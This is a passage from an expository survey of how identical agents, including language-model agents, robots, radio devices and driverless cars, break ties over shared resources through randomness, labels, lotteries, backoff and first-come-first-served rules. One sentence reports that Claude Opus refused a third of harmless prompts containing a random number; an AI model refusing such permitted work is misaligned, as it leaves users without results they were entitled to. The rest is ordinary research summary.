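Two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that reward players for choosing different actions. That is above the ceiling for two copies that have identical inputs and choose independently. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the other models' failures to the lack of a player index, but their set-up queried one copy as Player 1 and the other as Player 2. The stronger models probably used that difference.

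Yuan and colleagues studied the effect of names directly. In their test, DivvyBench, two agents have ten steps to collect eight targets. Neither can send messages or see the other's current choice. In the competitive version, a target counts only if exactly one agent picks it. In the cooperative version, both must pick it in the same step. A mixed version contains both kinds of target.

A public Leader or Follower label didn't help by itself. The agents never finished the competitive version, with or without labels, when the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, was 0. Both picked the most obvious target, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again. A higher temperature separated them on some steps but made them miss each other in the cooperative version.

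Asking each agent to predict the other helped somewhat, but in the competitive version the predictions were right only about 30% of the time. An agent that expects its copy to take the red ball reaches for the blue one, and so does its copy, because it reasons the same way.

Yuan and colleagues' method, Theory of Scene, adds instructions to the prompt. Each agent first works out whether the agents are competing for the same work, then whether each target needs one agent or all of them. It puts the targets in an order that every agent can derive, such as alphabetical order. If each target needs all the agents, they all take the first one on the list. If each target needs only one, the agents divide the list according to their labels.

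Averaged over the three versions, success rose from 71.1% for agents that predicted each other to 99.6%. The instructions explicitly state the rule for dividing the work, so the result mainly shows that copies of a model can follow such a rule reliably, not that they would come up with one. The rule also depends on the labels. At temperature 0, agents with the same instructions and identical descriptions finished the competitive version in 0.7% of runs. Numbering them A0 and A1 raised this to 92.7%, and the Leader and Follower labels raised it to 100%. Without names, agents finished only 11.3% of runs even at the highest temperature.

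Agents can also clash over how much to take. In GovSim, another of Yuan and colleagues' tests, agents harvest whole units from a shared pool that can sustain a total harvest of 50 units a round. With 100 agents, half must take one unit and half must take nothing, so no single choice is right for all of them.

*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can devise a way to stop making the same choice. Each agent in a ring of 3, 5 or 11 had to choose one of two colours, trying to differ from its neighbours. At least one pair must clash in a ring with an odd number of agents, so the aim was to reach a single clash. Agents could see the history of their neighbours' colours and keep private notes over 15 rounds. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 covered between 57.5% and 72.5% of the distance from the initial state to the best one, averaged over each run. The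 small model GPT-4.1 Nano never exceeded 4.4%, because its agents kept switching colours together.

The o3 agents escaped by waiting a round before they switched. A simple program that changes colour with probability 0.3 got closer to the best state, at 75% to 83.2%, though o3 was steadier once it got there. In a few additional runs, GPT-5.1 found the same solution as Angluin's successors: the agent with the smallest ID number switched and the others kept their colours. These agents had both ID numbers and random variation in their output, so the experiment can't show which of the two a model would need.

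### Is randomness necessary?

Patil and colleagues put "sometimes" in their title because randomness isn't always necessary. It is necessary when the agents are identical, have identical observations, act at the same moment and have no ID numbers. If any of these conditions fails, a deterministic policy may be enough. Agents with ID numbers solved Bridge, and in a game where food reappears at random places, Diamond Attention did about as well without its mask because the agents' positions already distinguished them.

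In an even smaller example from Boldi and colleagues, two identical machines joined by one link can't elect a leader if they act at the same time. They can if a scheduler runs one machine at a time, because running one first breaks the tie. This works even if the scheduler isn't designed to help them.

Some of these substitutes only move the randomness elsewhere. Fu and colleagues' separate policies act deterministically once trained, but random starting weights determined each agent's role. The developers must then install each policy on the right robot, which amounts to labeling the robots.

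A difference that helps agents choose different targets can also stop them from choosing the same one when they need to. Yuan and colleagues showed two language-model agents the same targets in opposite orders. For agents that simply picked the most useful action, success rose from 40.7% to 94.7% in the competitive version. It fell from 96.7% to zero in the cooperative version, because each agent now chose the first target on its own list. With Theory of Scene, which had the agents sort the targets by name, success was 99.3% in the competitive version and 93.3% in the cooperative one.

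Not every asymmetry helps identical agents choose differently. Boldi and colleagues describe a network in which one machine has a unique position. Anyone with a map of the network could identify it, but no deterministic program can elect a leader there, because the machines receive only their neighbours' messages and can't tell from those which of them is the exception.

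## Random tie-breaks and random retries

Agents that run copies of one policy need some difference between them, and randomness can provide it in two ways. A lottery can choose among the agents that claim a resource, or the agents can randomise their own behaviour by picking a resource at random or waiting a random time before they retry. A lottery takes place after the agents have chosen, so it can pick a winner but can't fill a resource that nobody claimed.

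If all three robots ask for charger 1, their favourite, the lottery delivers an average of 23/3, or about 7.7, and charger 2 stays idle. The best allocation sends A to charger 2 and B to charger 1 and delivers 8 + 9 = 17, so the lottery's efficiency is 0.45.

Letting the losers try charger 2 recovers part of the difference. If A wins charger 1, B and C draw lots for charger 2, which is worth 2.5 to them on average, so the total is 12.5. The total is 14.5 if B wins charger 1 and 9 if C does, for an average of 12. Even without retries, the robots would gain by ignoring their preferences and each tossing a coin to choose a charger. Each charger then has a 7/8 chance of attracting at least one robot, so the expected total is 7/8 × (23/3 + 13/3) = 10.5. That beats the 7.7 they get when all three choose charger 1, because charger 2 is now usually used.

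### One random choice each

Suppose *n* agents choose among *n* equally good resources that can each serve one agent. Every agent picks at random, independently, with equal chances. A given agent misses a given resource with probability 1 − 1/*n*, so all *n* agents miss it with probability (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If a lottery settles conflicts, a resource is in use whenever at least one agent turns up, and the expected fraction in use is

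$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n \;\to\; 1-\frac{1}{e}\approx 0.63$$

as *n* grows. If a conflict wastes the resource, exactly one agent must turn up. Any of the *n* agents can be that one, with probability 1/*n*, and the other *n* − 1 must all miss, so the fraction is

$$n\cdot\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1}=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1} \;\to\; \frac{1}{e}\approx 0.37$$

| Agents and resources | In use, with a lottery | In use, if conflicts waste the resource | Chance that all agents pick differently |
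|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 44% | 22% |
| 10 | 65% | 39% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% | practically 0 |

The last column gives the highest probability of a perfect split when identical agents choose independently. This probability falls sharply as the group grows, but the fraction of resources in use hardly changes after ten agents. The two middle columns differ by about 26% of the resources in a large group, because a lottery gives each resource that two or more agents picked to one of them.

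### Lunch in Kolkata

Labourers in Kolkata used to walk to very cheap restaurants for lunch. When too many came to the same one, some missed lunch, because walking to another would have made them late for work. *The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization* (Chakrabarti, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2007) models this with *N* customers who choose daily among *N* restaurants. Each restaurant serves one customer, drawn by lot from those who arrive, and all customers rank the restaurants the same way. Customers who choose at random fill 63% of the restaurants. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) has a harsher version, in which a restaurant with more than one customer serves nobody, and random choice fills only 37%.

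Customers can also learn from earlier days, but that often makes things worse. The figures below come from Chakrabarti and colleagues and a 2010 follow-up by Ghosh, Chatterjee and colleagues, *Statistics of the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem*.

| What each customer does | Restaurants in use |
|---|---|
| Chooses at random every day | 63% |
| Tries the top restaurant after a day with lunch, otherwise picks another at random | 43% |
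| Avoids every restaurant that had customers the day before | 46% |
| Returns to the same restaurant with probability 1/(yesterday's crowd there), otherwise picks another at random | 80% |
| Follows a planner's rota | 100% |

Avoiding restaurants that had customers yesterday fails because everybody does it at once. If a fraction *f* of the restaurants had customers yesterday, all *N* customers choose among the remaining (1 − *f*)*N* today. The fraction filled stays the same from day to day when *f* is about 0.46. Under the 80% strategy, a customer who was alone always returns and two customers who met each return with probability 1/2, so only customers who shared a restaurant move. On a typical day, about 20% of restaurants are then empty, 60% have one customer and 20% have two.

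If the restaurants are all equally good, customers can do better still when those who ate return to the same place and those who missed out pick a restaurant that was empty. At least one empty restaurant gains a customer every day, so everyone has a place within about *N* days. As with identical robots, the lottery's result lets customers with the same rule act differently, but they need to know which restaurants were empty. With very many restaurants, waiting *N* days isn't practical. *Achieving Maximum Utilization in Optimal Time for Learning or Convergence* (2023) puts the time to fill every restaurant at about 2.7*N* days under another crowd-avoiding strategy, and suggests that customers who remember only one day can fill at most about 80% of the restaurants, in around ten days.

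### Sharing one radio channel

Slotted ALOHA, a method for sharing a radio channel that grew out of work at the University of Hawaii, divides time into slots. A message gets through only if exactly one device transmits in that slot. If each of *N* devices transmits with probability *p*, the chance that a message gets through in a given slot is *Np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>. This is highest at *p* = 1/*N*, when one device transmits per slot on average, and it then equals (1 − 1/*N*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>. This is the same as the earlier 37% formula, with a slot in place of a resource.

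*Can Bandits Learn to Share a Channel?* (Szczech, Wojnar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether independent learners find this optimum when they don't know *N*. Each device was a bandit learner, a simple agent that repeatedly chooses among fixed options and learns only from the rewards. A successful transmission earned 1, a collision −1 and silence 0. With a learning rule called Softmax, the devices settled on nearly equal transmission probabilities. In large networks, they together used close to 37% of the slots, and Jain's index was above 0.93.

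The reward scheme probably explains much of this. Transmitting gives a higher average reward than silence when more than half of a device's transmissions succeed. If all devices transmit with the same probability and exactly half of transmissions succeed, (ln 2)/2, or about 35%, of slots in a large network carry a successful transmission, close to the maximum of 37%. Without the penalty for collisions, transmitting would never be worse than silence, and self-interested devices would have no reason to stay silent.

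Discrete Thompson sampling, another learning rule, used nearly every slot regardless of network size. One device transmitted all the time and the others almost never did. The 37% limit therefore applies to sharing at random with equal probabilities, and the channel can carry more. With 20 devices, such a monopoly has a Jain's index of about 0.05.

Agents can also learn when to transmit. *Distributed Transmission Control for Wireless Networks using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Farquhar, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) trained independent agents to share a channel that could carry two transmissions per step. When four agents could only transmit or stay silent, they averaged 1.23 successes per step. With a third option, to wait one step and then transmit, they averaged 1.84 and shared the channel almost equally. Two pairs taking turns would average 2, so the agents had probably learned something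 close to that. Adding more waiting times didn't help, and with six options the four agents averaged only 0.91.

### Backing off

A device that doesn't know how many others are competing can adjust how often it retries based on its own collisions. In binary exponential backoff, a message that has collided *k* times is resent in each step with probability 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, so each collision halves the retry rate. Variants run in Ethernet and in TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocols, and *Instability of backoff protocols with arbitrary arrival rates* (2022) notes that Google Drive and Amazon's cloud service tell their users to retry this way at busy times.

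Backoff still fails in the standard mathematical model, where new messages keep arriving at random and each sender can detect only its own collisions. A protocol is stable if the system keeps returning to a state with no messages waiting, after a finite time on average. Aldous (1987) proved that binary exponential backoff is unstable at every arrival rate above zero, even one message per thousand steps, and conjectured that the same holds for every backoff protocol. Goldberg and Lapinskas (2026) proved the conjecture in *The Instability of all Backoff Protocols*. Under binary exponential backoff, old messages accumulate, and although each is rarely sent, together they produce ever more transmissions per step.

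Ethernet works because its original design adds two limits to pure backoff. It discards a message after 16 collisions, and it allows at most 1,024 queues, with only the message at the head of each queue competing. Goldberg and Lapinskas point out that discarding messages after any fixed number of collisions makes every backoff protocol stable, though those messages are lost. A fixed team of robots resembles the system with queues, since the number of competitors can't grow. With enough queues, binary exponential backoff is unstable when messages arrive at more than half the channel's capacity, while a protocol that backs off more slowly is stable at any rate below full capacity.

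### Musical Chairs

When there are several channels, an agent that collides can try another, and the best retry rule is to settle on one as soon as possible. The usual model is the multi-player bandit, in which each of *N* players picks one of *K* options, called arms, in every round, and players who pick the same arm get nothing. Regret is the total reward lost compared with the best fixed assignment of players to arms.

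Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak (2015), in *Multi-Player Bandits*, proposed an algorithm called Musical Chairs for players who can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. Every player runs the same program:

1. For a fixed number of rounds, *T*<sub>0</sub>, pick arms at random and record the rewards and collisions.
2. Estimate *N* from the share of rounds with a collision, which should be close to 1 − (1 − 1/*K*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>. With ten arms, a player who collides in 34% of rounds concludes that there are five players.
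3. Rank the arms by average reward and keep the best *N*.
4. Draw one of these at random in each round until a round passes without a collision. Then stay on that arm for good, even if another player later lands on it.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every player ranks the arms and counts the players correctly, and the expected regret is then at most

$$N T_0 + 2e^2N^2$$

The bound doesn't depend on how long the game lasts, because collisions stop once every player has an arm. The learning phase adds much more regret than the phase in which players settle on separate arms. By Rosenski and colleagues' formula, counting the players among ten arms with 95% confidence takes about 18,000 rounds of random play, while settling adds at most about 370 units of regret for five players. Choosing *T*<sub>0</sub> also requires a lower limit on the gap in quality between the *N*th best arm and the next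 one.

For example, with two agents and two resources, the agents pick different resources with probability 1/2. If they collide, both draw again with the same chances, so they take 1/(1/2) = 2 rounds on average to separate, one of which is wasted. The general bound allows a regret of 59 here, so it is very loose. If a lottery settled the collision instead, the winner could stay and the loser could move to the other resource, so they would separate by round two at the latest.

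*A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2022) describes, alongside Musical Chairs, an older routine in which a player draws again after every collision, even when a newcomer to its arm caused it. The two routines take equally long with two players. With three players and three arms, Musical Chairs takes 3.75 rounds on average and the older routine takes 4.5, because in the older routine a player can lose an arm it had already settled on.

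Musical Chairs needs at least as many arms as players. If three robots ran its last step on two chargers, where a conflict blocks every robot involved, two could each settle on a charger, but the third would keep drawing chargers at random and block one of the other two in every round. The guarantee also assumes that all players value the arms alike, so nothing in the algorithm would direct A, rather than B, to charger 2. To handle players who come and go, Rosenski and colleagues restart the algorithm at regular intervals on a shared clock. The regret then grows roughly with the square root of *xT*, where *T* is the number of rounds and *x* is an upper bound on the number of players who enter or leave.

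### Collisions as messages

In later algorithms, players collide on purpose to share what they have learned about the arms. Two players reserve a round for a message from one to the other, where a collision stands for 1 and no collision stands for 0. Boursier and Perchet describe an algorithm called DPE1, in which an elected leader does all the exploring and signals the best arms to the others. When all players value the arms alike and can detect collisions, its regret grows with log *T* at exactly the lowest rate a central controller could achieve. Researchers had expected players without a controller to lose *N* times as much.

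In DPE1, however, the leader explores on everyone's behalf and bears the resulting regret. *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) spreads the exploration over all the players and has them take turns on the best arms. Total regret still grows with log *T*, but each of the *N* players bears only about 1/*N* of it.

The hardest version of the problem gives players nothing but their own reward, so a zero may mean a collision or just a bad channel. An adversary also sets the channel qualities, and can block any signal by keeping a channel at zero. Earlier methods had a regret of about *T*<sup>3/4</sup> for two players and *T*<sup>9/10</sup> for five, and their inventors conjectured that *T*<sup>2/3</sup> was the best possible even for two. Gan (2026), in *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision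 Information or Shared Randomness*, disproved this with a strategy whose regret is

$$O\!\left(m^{3/2}\sqrt{KT}\,\log^2(KmT)\right)$$

for *m* players. Apart from the logarithms, no strategy can improve on how this grows with *T* and *K*. Gan's central observation is that an adversary who sets the channels to zero also removes the reward that the players could have missed. A delayed message therefore costs little, however long the delay lasts.

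The players in Gan's setting know *m*, *K* and *T* and have distinct labels, which identical agents lack. The adversary must also fix all rewards in advance. If it can react to the players, every strategy without shared randomness can lose reward in proportion to *T*, even with two players, three arms and visible collisions.

These results concern very long games, and Boursier and Perchet regard the algorithms as far from ready for real networks. Signalling takes few rounds relative to *T*, but the number of rounds rises steeply with the numbers of players and arms. The simplest learners, which each run a standard single-player algorithm and ignore the others, do well on average, but in some runs they keep colliding until the game ends.

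### Nine language-model agents and two servers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested a lottery on groups of 16 language model agents in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Each agent had one job to complete on either of two servers before a deadline. Server A could do six jobs per round and server B two, and a lottery chose which requests to reject when a server received too many. Server A had recovered from an outage, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable. In the main tests, a program played the opening rounds identically for every group, leaving nine jobs unfinished and one round to play. The agents then received a record of a successful request to A. They couldn't send messages or see one another's choices.

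Suppose nine agents each send one job to either server A, which can complete six, or server B, which can complete two, and an overloaded server picks jobs at random. Sending six or seven agents to A and the rest to B completes eight jobs. If all nine choose A, only six jobs are completed and B is idle. Each agent then has a 6/9 chance of a place at A, but would be certain of one at B if it alone switched. If the agents choose independently with the same probability, they complete the most jobs on average, 7.40, when each picks A about 74% of the time.

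None of the five models reached 7.40. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 sent nearly every valid request to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite split its requests but favoured the smaller server and completed 4.88 jobs. Telling Luna and Haiku how many agents were still competing didn't solve the problem.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each agent's prompt without explaining its purpose. The nine agents in a group all received the same number in one condition and different numbers in another. Both conditions used the same set of prompts overall, grouped differently. The table gives the mean number of completed jobs over 24 groups.

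| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol chose A almost equally often in both conditions with numbers, in 160 and 158 of 216 decisions, but the conditions differed in which agents chose it. Sol tended to treat a high number as a reason to pick B, so when a whole group had the same high number, most of the group picked B. Opus isn't in the table because in an earlier test it refused a third of the prompts that contained a number.

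Haiku could use the numbers when given a rule. It was told to pick B if its number was below 0.22 and A otherwise, and it followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs, as did Sol. This result is slightly above 7.40 only because of the particular numbers drawn. Independent numbers can't reliably deliver eight jobs, because the number of agents that draw below 0.22 varies from group to group. Numbering the agents from one to nine and sending the first two to B would reliably deliver eight.

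Crowding on one server doesn't always waste capacity. With six jobs left, or with a second round to go, both Haiku and Luna lost nothing by choosing A. Information about earlier crowding can slow a group down. In a test without failures, where Luna could see the previous round's request counts, all 16 agents chose A, the ten that the lottery rejected all moved to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. When the counts were hidden, rejected agents mostly retried A and the group finished sooner. The crowd-avoiding customers in Kolkata make the same mistake of reacting to past crowding in the same way.

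### The El Farol bar

In the El Farol problem, which the economist Brian Arthur introduced in 1994, a bar is worth visiting only if not too many people go. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language-model agents repeatedly decide whether to request one unit of a limited resource. An agent scored +1 for requesting when there was enough for everyone who asked, or for staying away when there wasn't, and −1 otherwise.

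With four agents and two units, a round is overloaded when three or four agents ask for a unit. If each agent decides by tossing a coin, this happens in 5/16, or 31.25%, of rounds. The smaller models overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds and the larger ones in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson conclude that the agents did worse than coin tosses and that more capable models did worse than less capable ones.

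The coin toss is a demanding comparison because the agents were instructed to maximise their own score. When the other three agents toss coins, requesting succeeds half the time, but staying away succeeds only if all three request, which happens one time in eight. A self-interested agent should therefore request more than half the time. The two choices are equally likely to succeed when every agent requests with a probability of about 0.65, and independent agents who do this overload the resource in 57% of rounds. The smaller models overload it at close to that rate, so their overloads don't require any failure of reasoning. The larger models' rate of 72.5% is well above it.

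The comparison between small and large models is also uncertain. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their 43 runs varied several things at once, including the agents' assigned personalities and the method of adding randomness. Personality had a large effect. With three agents and one unit, groups of cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds and groups of optimists in 89%, while random requests would do so in 25.9%. The models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also old for 2026.

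Agents that never request the resource can't overload it, so a low overload rate isn't a success in itself. About a quarter of the agents across all runs rarely made a request, and three of them went 100 rounds without getting the resource.

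## First come, first served

First come, first served gives a contested resource to the agent that arrived first, so agents gain by arriving early, and the system has to record the order of arrival. A lottery would give a robot the same chance at a charger whether it arrived first or last.

At a single charger, the procedure has four steps:

1. A robot sends a claim, and the charger's software stamps it with the time it arrived.
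2. The software checks a flag that shows whether the charger is occupied. If the charger is free, the robot gets it and the software sets the flag.
3. If the charger is occupied, the robot joins a queue sorted by time stamp or moves on to another charger.
4. When the first robot leaves, the software gives the charger to the head of the queue, or clears the flag if nobody is waiting.

First come, first served doesn't require comparing what a charge is worth to each robot. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) uses the rule at road junctions and lists its advantages as simplicity and needing little information.

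First come, first served requires an agreed order in which claims arrive. A single charger can establish that order because every claim reaches the same program. If claims don't all arrive at one place, the agents need synchronized clocks. A robot whose clock runs slow puts time stamps on its claims that are too early, so it wins contests it should lose. Claims with exactly the same arrival time need a second rule to break the tie.

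*Replacing the Stop Sign* (VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes a version for driverless cars at small crossroads with no equipment at the junction. Each car within 75 metres repeatedly broadcasts its path and the times at which it expects to enter and leave. If the claims of two moving cars conflict, the car that expects to leave first has priority, so the order depends on forecasts and not on who sent a claim first. A car that has stopped at the junction has priority over a moving one. Between two stopped cars, the one on the right goes first. If neither is on the other's right, a car going straight on goes before one that is turning. If that doesn't settle the order, the car with the lower vehicle ID goes first.

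In simulation, the cars lost almost no time when fewer than 0.2 arrived per second, but traffic backed up at about 0.4. The system worked normally until 40% of messages between cars went missing. At losses of 40% to 60%, five of 1,200 half-hour runs had a collision.

### Six orders of arrival

Suppose robots A, B and C reach the two chargers one at a time, and each takes the best charger still free. The order of arrival then determines the total.

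| Order | Charger 1 | Charger 2 | Total | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A (10) | B (2) | 12 | 0.71 |
| A, C, B | A (10) | C (3) | 13 | 0.76 |
| B, A, C | B (9) | A (8) | 17 | 1.00 |
| B, C, A | B (9) | C (3) | 12 | 0.71 |
| C, A, B | C (4) | A (8) | 12 | 0.71 |
| C, B, A | C (4) | B (2) | 6 | 0.35 |

If all six orders are equally likely, the mean is 12. The lottery with a second draw for charger 2 has the same mean, because drawing one winner and then another amounts to drawing a random order of arrival. A queue is therefore no more efficient than repeated lotteries unless the robots that arrive early are the ones that should choose early.

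The robots that should choose first aren't always the ones with the highest values. The best order starts with B, although A values charger 1 more, because A gives up only 2 by moving to charger 2, while B would give up 7.

The mean is also a poor guide to daily totals if arrivals follow a pattern. If C's work keeps it next to the chargers, C usually arrives first, and the total is 12 or 6 on most days.

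A queue also lets robots wait, which none of the robots in the table do. If the order is A, B, C, then B can take charger 2 at once for a value of 2, or wait until A has finished with charger 1 and get 9, minus whatever it loses from the delay. Waiting is better for B if that loss is less than 7. If B waits, C takes charger 2, all three robots get a charge, and the total value is 22 minus B's loss.

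### Two arrivals in one time step

Most simulators advance in fixed steps. If two robots reach a charger 0.2 seconds apart within the same one-second step, the simulator loses their order. It must then use another rule, such as position in its agent list.

Menda, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Event-Driven Multi-Agent Decision Processes*, call this a race condition, the same term Terry and colleagues use for the effects of update order. In their example, two aircraft can each fly to one of two locations or stay where they are. Choosing the same location brings a large penalty, because they may crash, and choosing different ones brings a small reward. If one aircraft chooses slightly earlier, the second can see that choice and take the other location. If the time step is so long that they always choose at the same time, both may learn to stay where they are.

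Shorter steps reduce the problem, but the cost rises quickly with the number of agents. Menda and colleagues drew random event times for *N* agents, with *N* between 2 and 20, and looked for the step length at which the chance of two events sharing a step fell below 0.1. They repeated the draw 10,000 times for each of three probability distributions. The permitted step shrank roughly in proportion to

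$$\Delta T \propto N^{-2.2}$$

Halving the time step doubles the number of steps to compute, so the compute needed for a simulation with *N* agents grows roughly as *N*<sup>2.2</sup>. Going from 2 agents to 20 multiplies it by about 160.

The exponent comes from the number of pairs of events. Each pair has a small chance of sharing a step, proportional to the step's length. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so to hold the overall chance at 0.1, the step must shrink about as fast as the number of pairs grows. From 2 agents to 20, the number of pairs rises from 1 to 190, slightly faster than *N*², which probably accounts for the extra 0.2 in the exponent.

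An event-driven simulator avoids the problem by jumping from one event to the next, however close together they are. Its running time depends on the number of events, which often grows in proportion to the number of agents, so the same change from 2 agents to 20 takes about ten times as long to simulate. Exact ties are also so rare in this kind of simulator that the second rule hardly matters.

Menda and colleagues also showed that losing the order of events in training can make agents learn the wrong behavior. They trained three simulated aircraft to put out nine fires, using time steps of different lengths, and then tested them in an event-driven simulator. Each fire needed three seconds of attention, and an attempt lasted about three seconds with some random variation, so roughly half of attempts fell short. When steps were longer than a second, the simulator rounded the attempts up and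 every one succeeded. Aircraft trained this way learned that one attempt was enough and did much worse in the test, while steps shorter than a second did no harm. The researchers chose the numbers to make the effect visible. The experiment shows that coarse steps can do harm by losing the order between the end of an attempt and the end of a fire, but it doesn't measure the harm when two agents claim the same resource.

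### Racing for the charger

When arrival time decides who gets a resource, agents have a reason to spend effort on arriving early. A robot benefits equally from charging whether or not it rushed to get there, so the effort is wasted from the group's point of view.

In a simple model, the waste equals the whole value of the prize. Suppose a charge is worth 10 to each of two robots, and the faster one gets it. Each can burn extra energy to go faster, and the loser doesn't get that energy back. No fixed amount of spending is stable, because if one robot always spent 4, the other could spend 4.1 and win. In equilibrium, each robot picks its spending at random, with every amount between 0 and 10 equally likely. A robot that spends *x* then beats its rival with probability *x*/10, so its average gain is

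$$10 \cdot \frac{x}{10} - x = 0$$

whatever *x* it chooses. The robots spend 5 each on average, or 10 together. Economists call this kind of contest an all-pay auction. The usual measure of efficiency misses the loss entirely. The charger delivers its full 10, so efficiency is 1, although the robots as a pair are no better off than if the charger had not existed.

This result assumes that robots can spend as much as they like. If neither can spend more than 2, both spend 2, arrive together, and settle the tie by coin toss. Each gains 5 − 2 = 3 on average, and the race uses up 4 of the 10. A speed limit therefore preserves most of the prize but leaves the winner to chance. Robots also waste less when they value the prize very differently, because a robot with little to gain won't spend much.

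Agents that can't travel faster can still gain priority by requesting a resource earlier. A robot with a 60% charge may reserve the charger now because it expects to need one later, and the reservation keeps out a robot that is nearly empty. A robot that has finished charging may also stay plugged in, since leaving means going to the back of the queue next time. Staying has no downside for that robot but greatly delays those waiting. Designers can counter this by limiting how early agents may claim a resource and how long they may hold it. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues, for example, require cars to leave the junction by the time they announced.

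A lottery gives no advantage to speed if each agent can enter only once, but it makes waiting times less predictable. Suppose four robots are always waiting, because a new one arrives whenever one plugs in. In a queue, each new arrival plugs in on the fourth turn. If a lottery picks one of the four on each turn, the average wait is also four turns, but about 3% of robots are still waiting after twelve. A robot that can plan around a known wait may therefore prefer the queue.

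### The first offer wins

First come, first served can emerge among agents even when nobody has programmed it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which language-model agents buy restaurant meals or hire contractors for customers, and other agents sell for the businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, messages them, receives priced proposals and pays for one. Each order is a contested resource because only one business gets it. The customers' agents can wait and compare proposals.

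All the models tested chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10- to 30-fold. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the most open to later offers when it hired contractors, but it still chose the first proposal in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

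The order of the search results mattered much less. With three identical businesses on the list, the stronger models chose each about equally often, but a small model, Qwen3-4B, picked the third one in 57.1% of restaurant searches and 66.7% of contractor searches.

Accepting the first offer saves time and harms the customer only when a later offer is better. Some evidence suggests that it does cause harm. When agents got 100 search results instead of three, customers' total welfare (the value of orders that met their needs minus the prices they paid) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that early acceptance is part of the reason, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor offer first. They didn't separate that effect from the models' trouble with long lists.

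They also warn of an arms race in which businesses invest in quick replies instead of better or cheaper service. This is a forecast, because the businesses in the simulation didn't learn from lost orders and couldn't invest in anything. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare more proposals. A market could also remove the incentive to reply quickly by collecting proposals for a fixed period before showing any to the customer's agent.

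### Reservations at road junctions

Researchers have tested first come, first served at road junctions in more detail than almost anywhere else. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) replaces the traffic light with a program that takes reservations from driverless cars. The program divides the junction into a grid of tiles. An approaching car sends its expected arrival time and speed, its size, and how fast it can accelerate. The program then simulates the crossing moment by moment and rejects the request if the car would need a tile that another car has already reserved for that moment. Otherwise, it reserves each tile on the car's path for the moments when the car will be on it. A rejected car slows down and asks again.

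The contested resource here is a tile at a particular moment, so cars from different directions can cross together if they never need the same tile at once. In simulations with three lanes in each direction, average delay rose to about 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. It was never more than a second above the best possible figure, which Dresner and Stone found by letting simulated cars drive through one another. In an earlier test with one lane each way, traffic that overwhelmed every traffic-light setting delayed cars with reservations by less than a tenth of a second on average.

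These results required extra rules against early claims. If the car at the front of a lane failed to get a reservation, the cars behind it could still reserve tiles it needed, because they predicted they would be moving again soon. They then got stuck behind it and had to cancel, and the cycle could repeat many times. Dresner and Stone's program therefore estimates each car's distance from the junction by multiplying its expected arrival speed by the time until it arrives. After rejecting a car, the program rejects requests from cars farther back in that lane until a closer car has a reservation. To keep cars from flooding it with requests, the program also makes a rejected car wait up to half a second before sending another, with shorter waits for closer cars.

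*Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* (Levin, Boyles and Patel, 2016) describes several cases in which first come, first served does worse than traffic lights. In the simplest, a three-lane main road crosses a one-lane local road. In each six-second step, the junction can let through six cars from the main road, two from the local road, or a mixture, so each local car takes the place of three main-road cars. Six main-road cars and two local cars arrive in each of the first two steps, and no more arrive after that.

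If a traffic light gives the main road priority, its twelve cars pass without delay and the four local cars wait 12 seconds each, for a total of 48 seconds. Under first come, first served, three main-road cars and one local car go in each step. Eight cars wait 6 seconds and four wait 12, for a total of 96 seconds. This spreads the delay over more drivers, but the longest wait is still 12 seconds. The total doubles because the order doesn't depend on how many others each car holds up.

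In the second case, two cars on a long local road and six on a main road are due to reach a junction at the same moment. The local cars have no other junction in the way, so they can request a reservation six seconds sooner, and they get it. The six main-road cars then wait 6 seconds each, for a total of 36 seconds. A timed traffic light would have held the two local cars instead, for a total of 12 seconds. The local cars got priority only because their final stretch of road was longer.

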